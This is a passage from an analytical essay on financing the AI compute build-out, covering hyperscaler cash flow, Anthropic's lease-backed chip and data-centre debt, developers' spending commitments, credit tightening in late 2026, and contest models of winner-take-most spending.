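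Selling shares could raise far more. Alphabet's $85 billion was about 2.4% of its market value of $3.5 trillion at the end of October. Microsoft was worth $3.9 trillion. If both companies sold new shares equal to 5% of their market value and their share prices didn't change, they would raise about $370 billion, enough to cover the whole group's first-year borrowing in the example.

Share prices probably wouldn't stay the same. Alphabet's shares fell 6% in the month after it announced its share sale, and Meta's fell 5% to 7% after a report that it was considering one. Alphabet's shares fell over 12% on October 29, the day after it reported negative free cash flow for the quarter. That drop erased about $500 billion of market value, almost six times what the share sale had raised. Weak advertising sales and an investment loss also contributed to the drop.

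Shareholders might tolerate negative free cash flow for longer than these falls suggest. Ehsan quotes Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, as saying that investors care much more about earnings per share. All five companies remain profitable because capex reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation over the life of the equipment. But these delayed costs keep building up, and if AI revenue stayed low, depreciation on existing data centres would reduce profits for years, even after the companies stopped raising capex.

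So selling shares can greatly increase how much these companies can spend while investors expect AI to be profitable, but much less once investors stop expecting that. How much they can borrow also depends partly on this expectation, but lenders can rely on a company's older businesses for repayment too.

### Cash flow that already depends on AI

Operating cash flow already includes money from the AI services that hyperscalers sell, so adding AI revenue to the ceiling would count it twice. Amazon's cloud business grew 39% in a year and supplied $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating profit in the third quarter. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, partly because Google sold its own AI chips to other companies.

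Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have also signed contracts for $2.5 trillion of future revenue. According to 金融界, about 40% of it, or $998 billion, is due from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were losing money, so they may need outside investors to pay.

Cash flow would grow more slowly if AI revenue fell short. If cash flow grew 10% a year instead of 23% while capex stayed on its trend, new borrowing over three years would total 4.4 times yearly cash flow instead of 2.6, not counting the debt the companies already have.

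## Outside investors who fund AI developers ahead of revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to pay for their chips. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026 lenders had committed nearly all of the $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's case study of the deals, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

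Anthropic didn't take out these loans itself. It promised to pay rent for years, and other companies borrowed against that promise.

### How Anthropic financed its chips and data centres

The larger deal pays for more than one gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several banks, committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the loans, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so the debt grows roughly in step with the chips that secure it.

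The debt has three parts, called tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Covered by Broadcom | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, puts up none of the $34.5 billion but provides a backstop, a promise to cover part of the lenders' losses. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then pays whatever the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

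Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at an average interest rate of about 6% takes about $8.2 billion a year. That is nearly all the revenue Anthropic had when it announced its plans. The lenders were counting on revenue to grow, and so far it has, so the same payments are only about 12% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Five data-centre projects raised another $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. In each one, a project company borrows the money, builds the data centre and rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company. Fluidstack then supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, for example, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

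Google's support at Lake Mariner begins only when the lease begins, so until then lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. That may help explain why the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche.

### What the gap between 5.75% and 8.5% measures

The A2 lenders accepted 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Part of that difference comes from Broadcom's backstop, and the rest comes from A2 lenders being repaid first, which would lower their rate even without Broadcom. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as the most the backstop could be worth to investors.

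Even this upper limit assumes that lenders would have charged 8.5% on the B tranche without Broadcom in the deal. They might have charged more, because the B lenders would also benefit if Anthropic defaulted and Broadcom took over the lease and kept paying rent.

The gap also doesn't show how much Anthropic could have borrowed on its own. The B tranche is only $4.5 billion, or 13% of the total. Investors who would risk that much on Anthropic at 8.5% might have wanted a much higher rate to risk the full $34.5 billion, or might have refused to lend it.

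### Whether other deals can follow the same model

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. Investors arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before most of Anthropic's revenue growth, and a developer with more revenue can promise more rent. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first in a platform that would finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI, Anthropic and others through 2028. If Anthropic pays on time, lenders should find later deals easier to judge.

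Twenty gigawatts on the same terms would require about $690 billion of debt, with Broadcom liable for up to $580 billion. That is about as much as all the debt Moody's counted at the five hyperscalers in early 2026. Broadcom's liability on each deal falls as the developer pays rent, so its total liability would peak below $580 billion. Even so, either other guarantors would probably have to share the liability or lenders would have to accept less protection.

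The guarantors also depend on AI. Broadcom and Google gain when developers deploy more TPUs, so they have a reason to offer guarantees that a disinterested insurer might refuse. If demand for AI slumped, developers would struggle to pay rent, used chips would lose value, and Broadcom would sell fewer new ones. Lenders would therefore need the guarantees most when the guarantors were weakest, though Google has a large advertising business to fall back on.

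Nvidia has already reduced its support for OpenAI twice. A $100 billion letter of intent became a $30 billion equity stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In August, Nvidia cut a proposed guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data centre from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026).

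The second cut may be smaller than it looks. The new guarantee covers the first 4.25-gigawatt phase of an 8-gigawatt campus, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). If the original offer covered the whole campus, Nvidia's support per gigawatt fell only about 10%, from $31 billion to $28 billion. But the second phase will need separate backing later, when lenders may be less willing.

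Anthropic is also an unusually favourable case. Its revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, and Epoch AI published its study after that growth. A developer whose revenue had stalled would have struggled to pay the same rent.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's November filing for its initial public offering (IPO) shows that its commitments now extend far beyond these deals. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The filing attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

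The loss is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic can't cover its costs. Short-term compute is expensive, so Anthropic has a strong reason to sign long-term contracts, but these commit it to payments long before it knows how much compute its customers will want.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About half, $447.5 billion, is due through 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that set no fixed amount.

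If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030, $159 billion less than its commitments for that period. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That would cover most of the shortfall but leave nothing for staff or other costs. If revenue doubled soon and then stopped growing, Anthropic would take in about $576 billion, $129 billion more than the commitments. Anthropic therefore needs more growth to meet its commitments, but far less than it has had in the past year.

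### What OpenAI plans to spend

OpenAI has increased its spending plans while finding it harder to raise money. In February it told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that a July presentation put spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. The second figure is 43% higher, but the two may not cover the same things, so the true increase could be smaller.

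In its July plan, OpenAI projects that revenue will grow 77% a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, which is slower than its recent growth. At a steady 77%, revenue over the five years would total about $760 billion, still less than the compute bill. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it generates, down from $305 billion in the May plan. That shortfall could fall even though planned spending rose because partners finance much of the construction.

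For every 10% that revenue falls short of this plan, OpenAI would have about $76 billion less over the period. It would have to raise that money or spend less.

In the autumn, OpenAI struggled to raise even a much smaller amount. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company first sought $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, then about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after some investors reduced their commitments. By November 7 it had raised $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). That covers about ten weeks of negative cash flow at the average rate in OpenAI's plan.

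*Portents Of Doom* (2026), a blog post that collects signs of an AI bubble, quotes an argument that OpenAI pays for compute out of new funding, and that investors will provide it only if each round values the company higher than the last. The first claim is partly true, since OpenAI's plan depends on outside money. The second is too strong, because a company can sell shares at a lower price if its existing owners accept a smaller stake. Each year, OpenAI could raise $56 billion by selling 4.4% of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation, or about 9% at half that valuation. But a falling valuation might make lenders doubt that OpenAI will pay its rent, which would affect far more money than the share sale.

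### Firm obligations and cancellable plans

Headline totals mix contracts that a developer must honour with plans it can drop. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally based on filings and company announcements, separates the two where possible. It leaves out most data-centre leases, so its total for Anthropic is lower than the one in Anthropic's filing.

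| Signed compute contracts | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cancelable | $441.7 billion | None identified |
| Partly cancellable | $218 billion | $42.4 billion |
| Terms undisclosed or other | About $12 billion | $688 billion |
| Total | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |

Anthropic's minimum-spending contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are non-cancelable unless the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Without such a breach, Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the compute. OpenAI has made no public filing, and its suppliers' documents don't show whether it could leave most of its contracts, so its obligations could be as firm as Anthropic's or much looser.

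A contract's headline value can be much larger than the amount firmly committed. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029, up to $45 billion in total, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Only about $3.75 billion, or three months of payments, is therefore firm at any time.

Some commitments also depend on whether other parties can borrow. Anthropic's filing lists $213.8 billion of arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that start only if certain conditions are met. AIStockWire notes that one condition of some leases is that the landlord obtains financing. If lenders withdrew, a data centre under such a lease might never open, even if Anthropic still wanted it and could afford the rent.

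If funding tightened, firm contracts would soften the early effect on frontier compute. A developer that has to pay for capacity anyway will probably use it and save money by signing fewer new contracts. Compute growth would then slow a year or more later, when the capacity the developer didn't order would have come online. But a developer can't pay money it doesn't have, and a supplier whose largest customer was close to default might prefer to renegotiate.

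### How funding would tighten

Lenders who doubt a borrower usually charge more interest before they refuse to lend. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields on the highest-rated data-centre bonds rose from below 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7% in November. Bank analysts warned that selling such bonds would become much harder near 8%. Part of the rise is unrelated to AI, since the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5.3% in October. The credit spread, the extra interest a borrower pays above what a government pays, is the part that reflects doubt about the borrower.

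Higher rates affect buildings much more than chips. The table shows the level yearly payment needed to repay $100 of debt.

| Interest rate | Chips, repaid over 5 years | Buildings, repaid over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $23.70 | $8.70 |
| 8% | $25.00 | $10.20 |
| 15% | $29.80 | $16.00 |

Raising the interest rate from 6% to 8% increases the cost of chips by only about 5%, because most of each payment on them repays principal, but it increases the cost of buildings by 17%. Neither increase matters much to a developer whose revenue is doubling. Rates near 15% are a more serious problem, mostly because lenders who want that much are close to refusing to lend.

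CoreWeave, a neocloud that rents chips to OpenAI, had reached that point by mid-October. Its bonds from April yielded over 15%, according to 龙's *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱*, a Chinese report on the credit market. Insuring $100 of its debt against default cost $8.81 a year. By November 5 the price was $12.68, a record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report. A standard approximation turns these prices into probabilities:

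chance of default within 5 years = 1 − e^(−5 × yearly price ÷ share of debt lost in a default)

Assuming lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the chance of default implied by the price of insurance against it rose from 52% to 65%. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk.

CoreWeave had $104 billion of orders it hadn't yet delivered, but a company in its position may still be unable to borrow the money to repay old debt when it falls due. It would then have to repay lenders with cash it had meant to spend on chips, or default. Anthropic's chip deal carries less of this risk because the rent repays the debt over the life of the lease.

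Smaller equity rounds make a developer a riskier tenant, because it uses shareholders' money to pay rent when sales disappoint. Its landlords' lenders may then want higher interest or a stronger backstop, and suppliers may have little room to offer one. Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, said in October that capital was the biggest constraint on AI. Ma (2026) reports in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* that a large European bank was also approaching the limit of what it could lend to the sector.

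So far funding has tightened unevenly. Ma reports that Bank of America analysts still saw ample capital in late October for companies with investment-grade ratings and for projects with supplier backstops. This fits Epoch AI's view that supplier support makes lending possible, but it also means developers depend on a small group of companies with strong credit. Smaller cloud companies are already short of money, so developers that rent from them may get less compute than they have signed for.

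### The share fall of November 2026

On November 5 the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 4.4%, led by shares tied to AI data centres, according to AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its October record. Nvidia lost 9% and its rival AMD 17%, while Amazon and Alphabet each lost only 2.2%.

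The immediate cause of the fall was investors' fear of new restrictions on data-centre construction, after the Democratic Party's sweeping victories in the midterm elections. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the US capacity due to open in 2028. Investors were already worried about returns on AI spending and the finances of neoclouds, which probably made the fall worse, but doubts about AI revenue don't explain all of it.

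Frontier developers showed little sign of changing their compute plans in response. Anthropic's committed spending rose from $895.4 billion in its November 2 filing to about $900.9 billion in its November 10 filing. Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects run by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, all smaller data-centre companies, which is a much milder step than cancelling them. Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026), a news digest, lists two US power companies that kept or enlarged their investment plans after the election.

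Equity investors also came back quickly, at least for Anthropic. According to the same digest, from November 7, prospective buyers in Anthropic's IPO were discussing a valuation of $1.1 trillion. On November 18 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). OpenAI's funding round had reached about $11 billion by December 2 but was still incomplete, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

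## Betting on a winner-take-most market for advanced AI

Shareholders and executives may accept years of weak sales if they believe that the company that leads in AI will eventually earn a fortune. In a winner-take-most market, one company gets most of the profits and its rivals share the rest. People who expect AI to become such a market can defend spending ahead of revenue with three assumptions:

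1. The first company to build very capable AI will capture most of a huge prize.
2. A company with more compute is more likely to be first.
3. The extra chance of winning is worth more than the compute costs.

If all three are true, a company should keep spending even if it has no AI revenue today. Funders who believe them would have a reason to keep increasing spending when returns disappoint, contrary to premise 3 of the revenue-gap argument.

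### Who holds this view

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came close to making this argument in September 2025. Lazarus (2025), in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, reports that Zuckerberg thought a collapse was "definitely a possibility" but considered it riskier to build too slowly. He said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that a company that planned for superintelligence in five years, when it was possible in three, would be "out of position" on what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

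Masayoshi Son runs SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that owns about 13% of OpenAI. In June 2025 Son said SoftBank wanted a position in superintelligence like that of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which benefit from a "winner takes all" dynamic, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025). A year later Son (2026), in *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, repeated the aim and rejected talk of a bubble. But all three of Son's example companies did very well, so they fit a market with several winners at least as well as a market with one.

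In a16z's *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI*, the investor Gavin Baker says that Google's co-founder Larry Page "apparently" told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose the race. Baker thinks that Google, and perhaps Meta, see winning as a matter of survival, partly because they want to protect their existing businesses. However, Lake (2025), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won’t be just one winner*, reports that Google's chief executive has said publicly that several companies can succeed.

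### The value of a slightly better chance

A company that wants to know whether extra spending is worthwhile can compare it with the prize:

extra chance needed = extra spending ÷ value of the prize

A company competing for a prize worth $10 trillion breaks even on an extra $200 billion of spending if it raises the company's chance of winning by two percentage points, for instance from 25% to 27%.

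A valuation of $10 trillion is about two and a half times Microsoft's market value in October 2026. If shareholders want a 12% return and profits stay constant, a company must earn $1.2 trillion a year to be worth that much. Those profits would equal only 2.4% of the world's wages, so the valuation is not absurd if AI can do a large share of the world's work.

The weak point of this argument is its estimate of the chance of winning. Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, calls this kind of reasoning "lottery-ticket thinking". Marks (2025), in *Is It a Bubble?*, gives the example of Etched, a startup that raised $120 million to build an AI chip. If success would make Etched worth $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of success is worth $1 billion, over eight times the investment. Marks does not object to the method but warns that a trillion-dollar payoff can overwhelm good judgement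 about the inputs. With a 0.01% chance, the same investment loses money on average, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% one. It is just as hard to tell whether spending $200 billion raises a company's chance of winning by two percentage points or by half a point.

Son's public case has the same weakness. In July 2026 he said that AI would cost $5 trillion a year by 2040, which would be "a rounding error" if AI revenue made up 20% of world GDP. His case depends on that 20%, and The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* notes that he didn't explain either number. At today's world output, 20% is about $23 trillion, so $5 trillion would be 21% of AI revenue. That is too large to be a rounding error, though it is within the 25% that Bain thinks cloud providers can sustain.

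### When several companies make the same bet

The break-even calculation assumes that rivals' spending stays fixed. But rivals can do the same calculation, and when they all spend more, each company's chance of winning stays the same.

Economists study this situation with contest models. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* presents the basic one, and its best-known form is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody gets their money back:

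expected profit = (own spending ÷ total spending) × prize − own spending

A company should spend more as long as an extra dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings. If n equal rivals all follow this rule, each one spends:

(n − 1) ÷ n² × prize

| Equal rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
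| 4 | 19% | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |

Four companies competing for $10 trillion would each spend about $1.9 trillion for a 25% chance of winning it. That chance is worth $2.5 trillion, so each company expects to gain about $600 billion, and entering is rational. One company makes about $8.1 trillion, and the other three lose $1.9 trillion each.

If all four cut their spending in half, each would still have a 25% chance, and its expected profit would rise to about $1.6 trillion. None of them will cut spending alone, because the other three would then have better odds. So each company's spending can be sensible even though the industry wastes most of the prize.

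Some contests waste even more. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) covers Tullock contests in which an exponent, τ, sets how strongly spending affects the odds of winning. In the basic contest τ is 1, and a company that spends twice as much as a rival has twice the rival's chance. When τ is 1⅓, it has about 2.5 times the rival's chance, and four equal rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. In *Search Contests* (2026), players pay for one attempt after another until they have a result good enough to submit. Their total spending also equals the value of the prize on average, however many players there are, and each expects to make no profit.

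These formulas don't include current sales. In the basic contest, companies that believe the prize is twice as large spend twice as much. The effect can be stronger if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) includes a case where doubling the prize quadruples spending. Spending based on beliefs about the prize can therefore continue through years of poor sales, but it can also fall quickly while sales are rising if investors decide the prize is smaller than they thought.

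It would not take extreme beliefs about the value of winning the AI market to explain today's spending plans. Analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend $5.8 trillion on capex from 2026 to 2030. If three-quarters of that goes to AI, they will spend about $4.4 trillion on it. Five equal rivals would spend that much competing for a prize worth about $5.4 trillion, or roughly 1.4 times Microsoft's market value. Since much of the capacity will also serve paying customers, a smaller prize would be enough to explain the spending. Hopes of winning such a prize could therefore be driving the spending, but this calculation doesn't show that they are.

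Economic models differ on whether more rivals means more spending. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each AI lab races harder when there are more labs. By contrast, *Power Couple* (2026), a model of AI growth and energy investment, finds that a dominant developer has more reason to expand its compute than one with a close rival. This result comes from a version in which two developers compete on price as well as capability, so better AI models add less to their revenue.

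The effect of adding rivals on total spending depends mainly on whether competition shrinks the prize. In the basic contest, where the prize is fixed, going from two rivals to four raises total spending from 50% of the prize to 75%. If price competition among four rivals reduces the prize by more than a third, they spend less in total than two rivals would have spent competing for the full prize.

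### How long a lead would last

The prize is worth $10 trillion if the winner earns $1.2 trillion a year indefinitely, but much less if rivals catch up and compete those profits away. The table shows how this changes the break-even chance for an extra $200 billion, using the same 12% return.

| Winner's profits last | Value of the prize | Extra chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $0.6 trillion | 36 percentage points |
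| 1 year | $1.1 trillion | 19 |
| 2 years | $2.0 trillion | 10 |
| 5 years | $4.3 trillion | 4.6 |
| 10 years | $6.8 trillion | 2.9 |
| Forever | $10 trillion | 2 |

So far, leads in AI have been short. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. Manidis and Roberts (2026), in *The Commanding Heights*, argue that new frontier models become commodities within months. They expect the lasting wealth to go to whoever controls what AI has to pass through to be useful, and note that Gutenberg went insolvent despite introducing the printing press to Europe. The recent fall in the prices of leading American models is some evidence for their view.

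On the other hand, a model that is nearly as good as the best one may not be a substitute for it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* separates performance measures that have a ceiling from those that don't. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the lead of frontier models disappears as cheap models improve. The length of task that a model can complete has no ceiling, so a developer that keeps spending more can stay ahead on that measure indefinitely.

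Suppose the leading model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the second-best model on 2%. Customers would barely notice the difference on a one-step task. But if one failed step makes the whole task fail, the leader has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row and the second-best model only 34. Customers with short tasks will buy the cheaper model, while those with long tasks may pay a lot for the better one. The value of a lead therefore depends on how many customers have long tasks. In a few markets, such as government contracts that go to the best-performing model, even a tiny lead could win all the business.

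Leaders may also be able to extend their lead. Baker once called a frontier model without unique data and wide distribution "the fastest depreciating asset in history", but changed his mind when developers began training models to reason. That training can draw on a large user base, so a popular model can improve faster. Baker also thinks a developer is at a big disadvantage if it has no advanced model of its own to help train the next one, so he sees Chinese open models as a great help to American companies trying to catch up.

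The most important reply is that AI may soon do much of the research that improves AI. A developer a few months ahead could then keep extending its lead, so a short lead today might be worth nearly the full $10 trillion. If research doesn't accelerate that much, the record of competitors staying close behind the leader is a serious problem for the first assumption.

Even in a market with one winner, the winner may not be one of today's leaders. The search engine Lycos and the social network MySpace led their markets early and lost to Google and Facebook. Marks quotes Warren Buffett's observation that only three of 2,000 American car companies survived, so cars were a bad investment for most of their backers even though they changed the country.

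### How far compute decides the race

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much extra compute might help a lab. In the model, three equal labs start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning the commercial prize.

Gan's equations imply that a lab with twice the research compute of its rivals would finish 3.6 months earlier and raise its chance of winning from 33% to about 40%. With half the compute, it would finish about four months later and have a 27% chance. Compute matters less here than in the basic contest, where doubling spending against two rivals raises the chance from 33% to 50%. Even so, an extra 6.3 percentage points of a $10 trillion prize is worth $630 billion, though the lab would lose this gain if its rivals doubled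 their compute too.

Gan calculated these percentages, rather than measuring them, by assuming that racing labs devote half their compute to research. They show how much a head start must matter to labs for that split to be their best choice. This is what labs would have to believe, and they could be wrong.

Meta's experience suggests that money alone doesn't make a company a leading AI developer. Meta is among the largest buyers of AI chips, yet Baker counted only Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as leaders. Researchers, data and good decisions also matter, and a company can't buy them as predictably as it buys chips.

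The rental market weakens the link further. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a company can win without owning the most data centres. When chips are scarce, competing bids also drive up rents, so chip makers and data-centre owners get part of the prize no matter who wins.

However, the bet is safer for companies that own their data centres. The contest model assumes that losers get nothing back, but a real company that falls behind can rent its chips to the leader, as SpaceX does to Anthropic. If it recovered half of an extra $200 billion from renting, it would need only one additional percentage point of a $10 trillion prize to break even. Renting helps a developer that loses while AI thrives, but if demand for AI is weak everywhere, the chips lose value too.

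### Whether a winner could keep the prize

A company that took over much of the world's work would attract heavy taxes, antitrust cases and perhaps nationalisation. If investors expect governments to take half the prize, an extra $200 billion has to raise the chance of winning by four percentage points instead of two to be worth spending. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A company that expected this would want to survive the bust, which might mean spending less now.

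Regulators could also reduce the value of speed. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by going faster. A common limit on the share of compute that labs use for research would stretch the 18 months to 69, but it has to apply to every lab, since one that slows down alone achieves much less.

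The leading developer may also struggle to sell its best models. Allen (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. A developer can still use an unreleased model for its own research, but it can't charge customers for it. A catastrophe caused by AI could also eliminate the prize. A 25% chance of that would reduce the expected value of a $10 trillion prize to $7.5 trillion, and in Gan's model, racing makes a catastrophe more likely.

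### Why the argument works better for shareholders than for lenders

Shareholders have a reason to fund a company that is trying to win the market, because they own part of whatever it wins. Lenders receive only interest and repayment, however large the prize. In a memo passage that Morningstar reproduces, Marks makes this point about investors who back a whole group of rivals. Gains on the winner's shares can cover the losses on all the others, but interest from the winner isn't enough to cover the losses on loans to the rest.

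Suppose an investor puts $100 into each of four developers and only one succeeds. If the winner's shares rise tenfold and the others become worthless, the $400 turns into $1,000. Now suppose a lender provides the same amounts for five years at 8.5% simple interest, the rate on the unguaranteed part of Anthropic's chip financing. The winner pays back $142.50. If the lender recovers 40% of the principal on each failed loan and no interest, it gets back $262.50 in total, a loss of about a third. To break even, it would have to charge 36% a year.

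Lenders to AI companies therefore want other protection, such as the backstop and the claim on chips in Anthropic's deal. They do benefit indirectly from shareholders' optimism, because a developer that can sell shares is more likely to pay its rent.

SoftBank could run short of cash even if its OpenAI stake is worth far more than the loan that helped fund it. Its total investment in OpenAI has reached about $64.6 billion, partly funded by a $40 billion bridge loan, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’* (2026). Son says SoftBank is in "total offence mode". Lenders have charged rates that reflect the risk, and S&P has lowered its outlook on SoftBank's credit because the OpenAI stake could leave the company short of cash. At OpenAI's autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 13% stake would be worth about $160 billion, four times the loan. But SoftBank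 can't easily sell a stake that size quickly, especially when other investors are having doubts.

Zuckerberg made a similar distinction, saying that Meta would survive if its AI spending failed, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on continuing to raise money. When hyperscalers could pay for capex from operating cash flow, their managers were betting shareholders' money and didn't need lenders to agree. Now that capex has overtaken cash flow, faster capex growth depends on issuing shares or borrowing, and the winner-take-most argument gives lenders little reason to lend.

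### How to tell whether spending depends on sales

It's hard to tell so far whether companies are betting on a winner-take-most market, because AI revenue and capex have both risen quickly. Baker says the return on invested capital of the largest public buyers of AI chips rose by about ten percentage points after they increased capex. A company with returns like that would want to expand whether or not it expected one company to win most of the market.

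The clearest evidence that spending no longer depended on revenue would be companies raising their capex plans after several quarters of weak AI sales, when they could have cut them. Another sign would be a developer that moved scarce chips from paying customers to research, giving up revenue for a better chance of leading. Companies might also change their budgets when a rival releases a better model or announces a larger data centre, rather than when their own sales forecasts change.

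Share and bond prices are weaker evidence. If investors were mainly betting on the prize for winning the market, we would expect shares to hold up while lenders demanded higher rates. That roughly describes November 2026, when Anthropic's shares sold above the expected range even though yields on data-centre bonds had risen. But Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, which gave buyers an ordinary reason to want the shares. Alphabet's shares also fell sharply after it reported negative free cash flow. Even allowing for its weak advertising sales, the drop suggests that many shareholders still expect AI spending to pay for itself fairly soon.

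## Defensive spending by technology companies and strategic spending by governments

Defensive spending is meant to protect profit a company already has. It can lead a company to spend heavily on AI even if the company doubts that anyone will win the AI market outright. Google, for example, earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results. If people take their questions to a rival's chatbot instead of searching Google, Google loses that money even if the chatbot never makes a profit.

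The main difference from betting on a winner-take-most prize is that defensive spending has a ceiling. An optimist can imagine a prize of any size, but a company's existing profit is in its accounts:

most worth spending = value of the profit at risk × reduction in the chance of losing it

### What Google and Meta have to defend

Google Services, the part of Alphabet that includes Search and YouTube, had an operating income of $39.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $157 billion a year before tax, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). If that profit stays constant and shareholders want a 12% return, the business is worth about $1.3 trillion. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capex in 2026. The table shows how much Alphabet could sensibly spend to protect Google Services, and how many years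 of capex that would cover at $200 billion a year.

| Reduction in the chance of losing the profit | Most worth spending | Years at $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | $130 billion | 0.7 |
| 25 | $330 billion | 1.6 |
| 50 | $650 billion | 3.3 |
| 100 | $1.3 trillion | 6.5 |

One year of capex is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the profit by about 15 percentage points. If the prize were worth $10 trillion, the same spending would need to raise the chance of winning it by only two percentage points.

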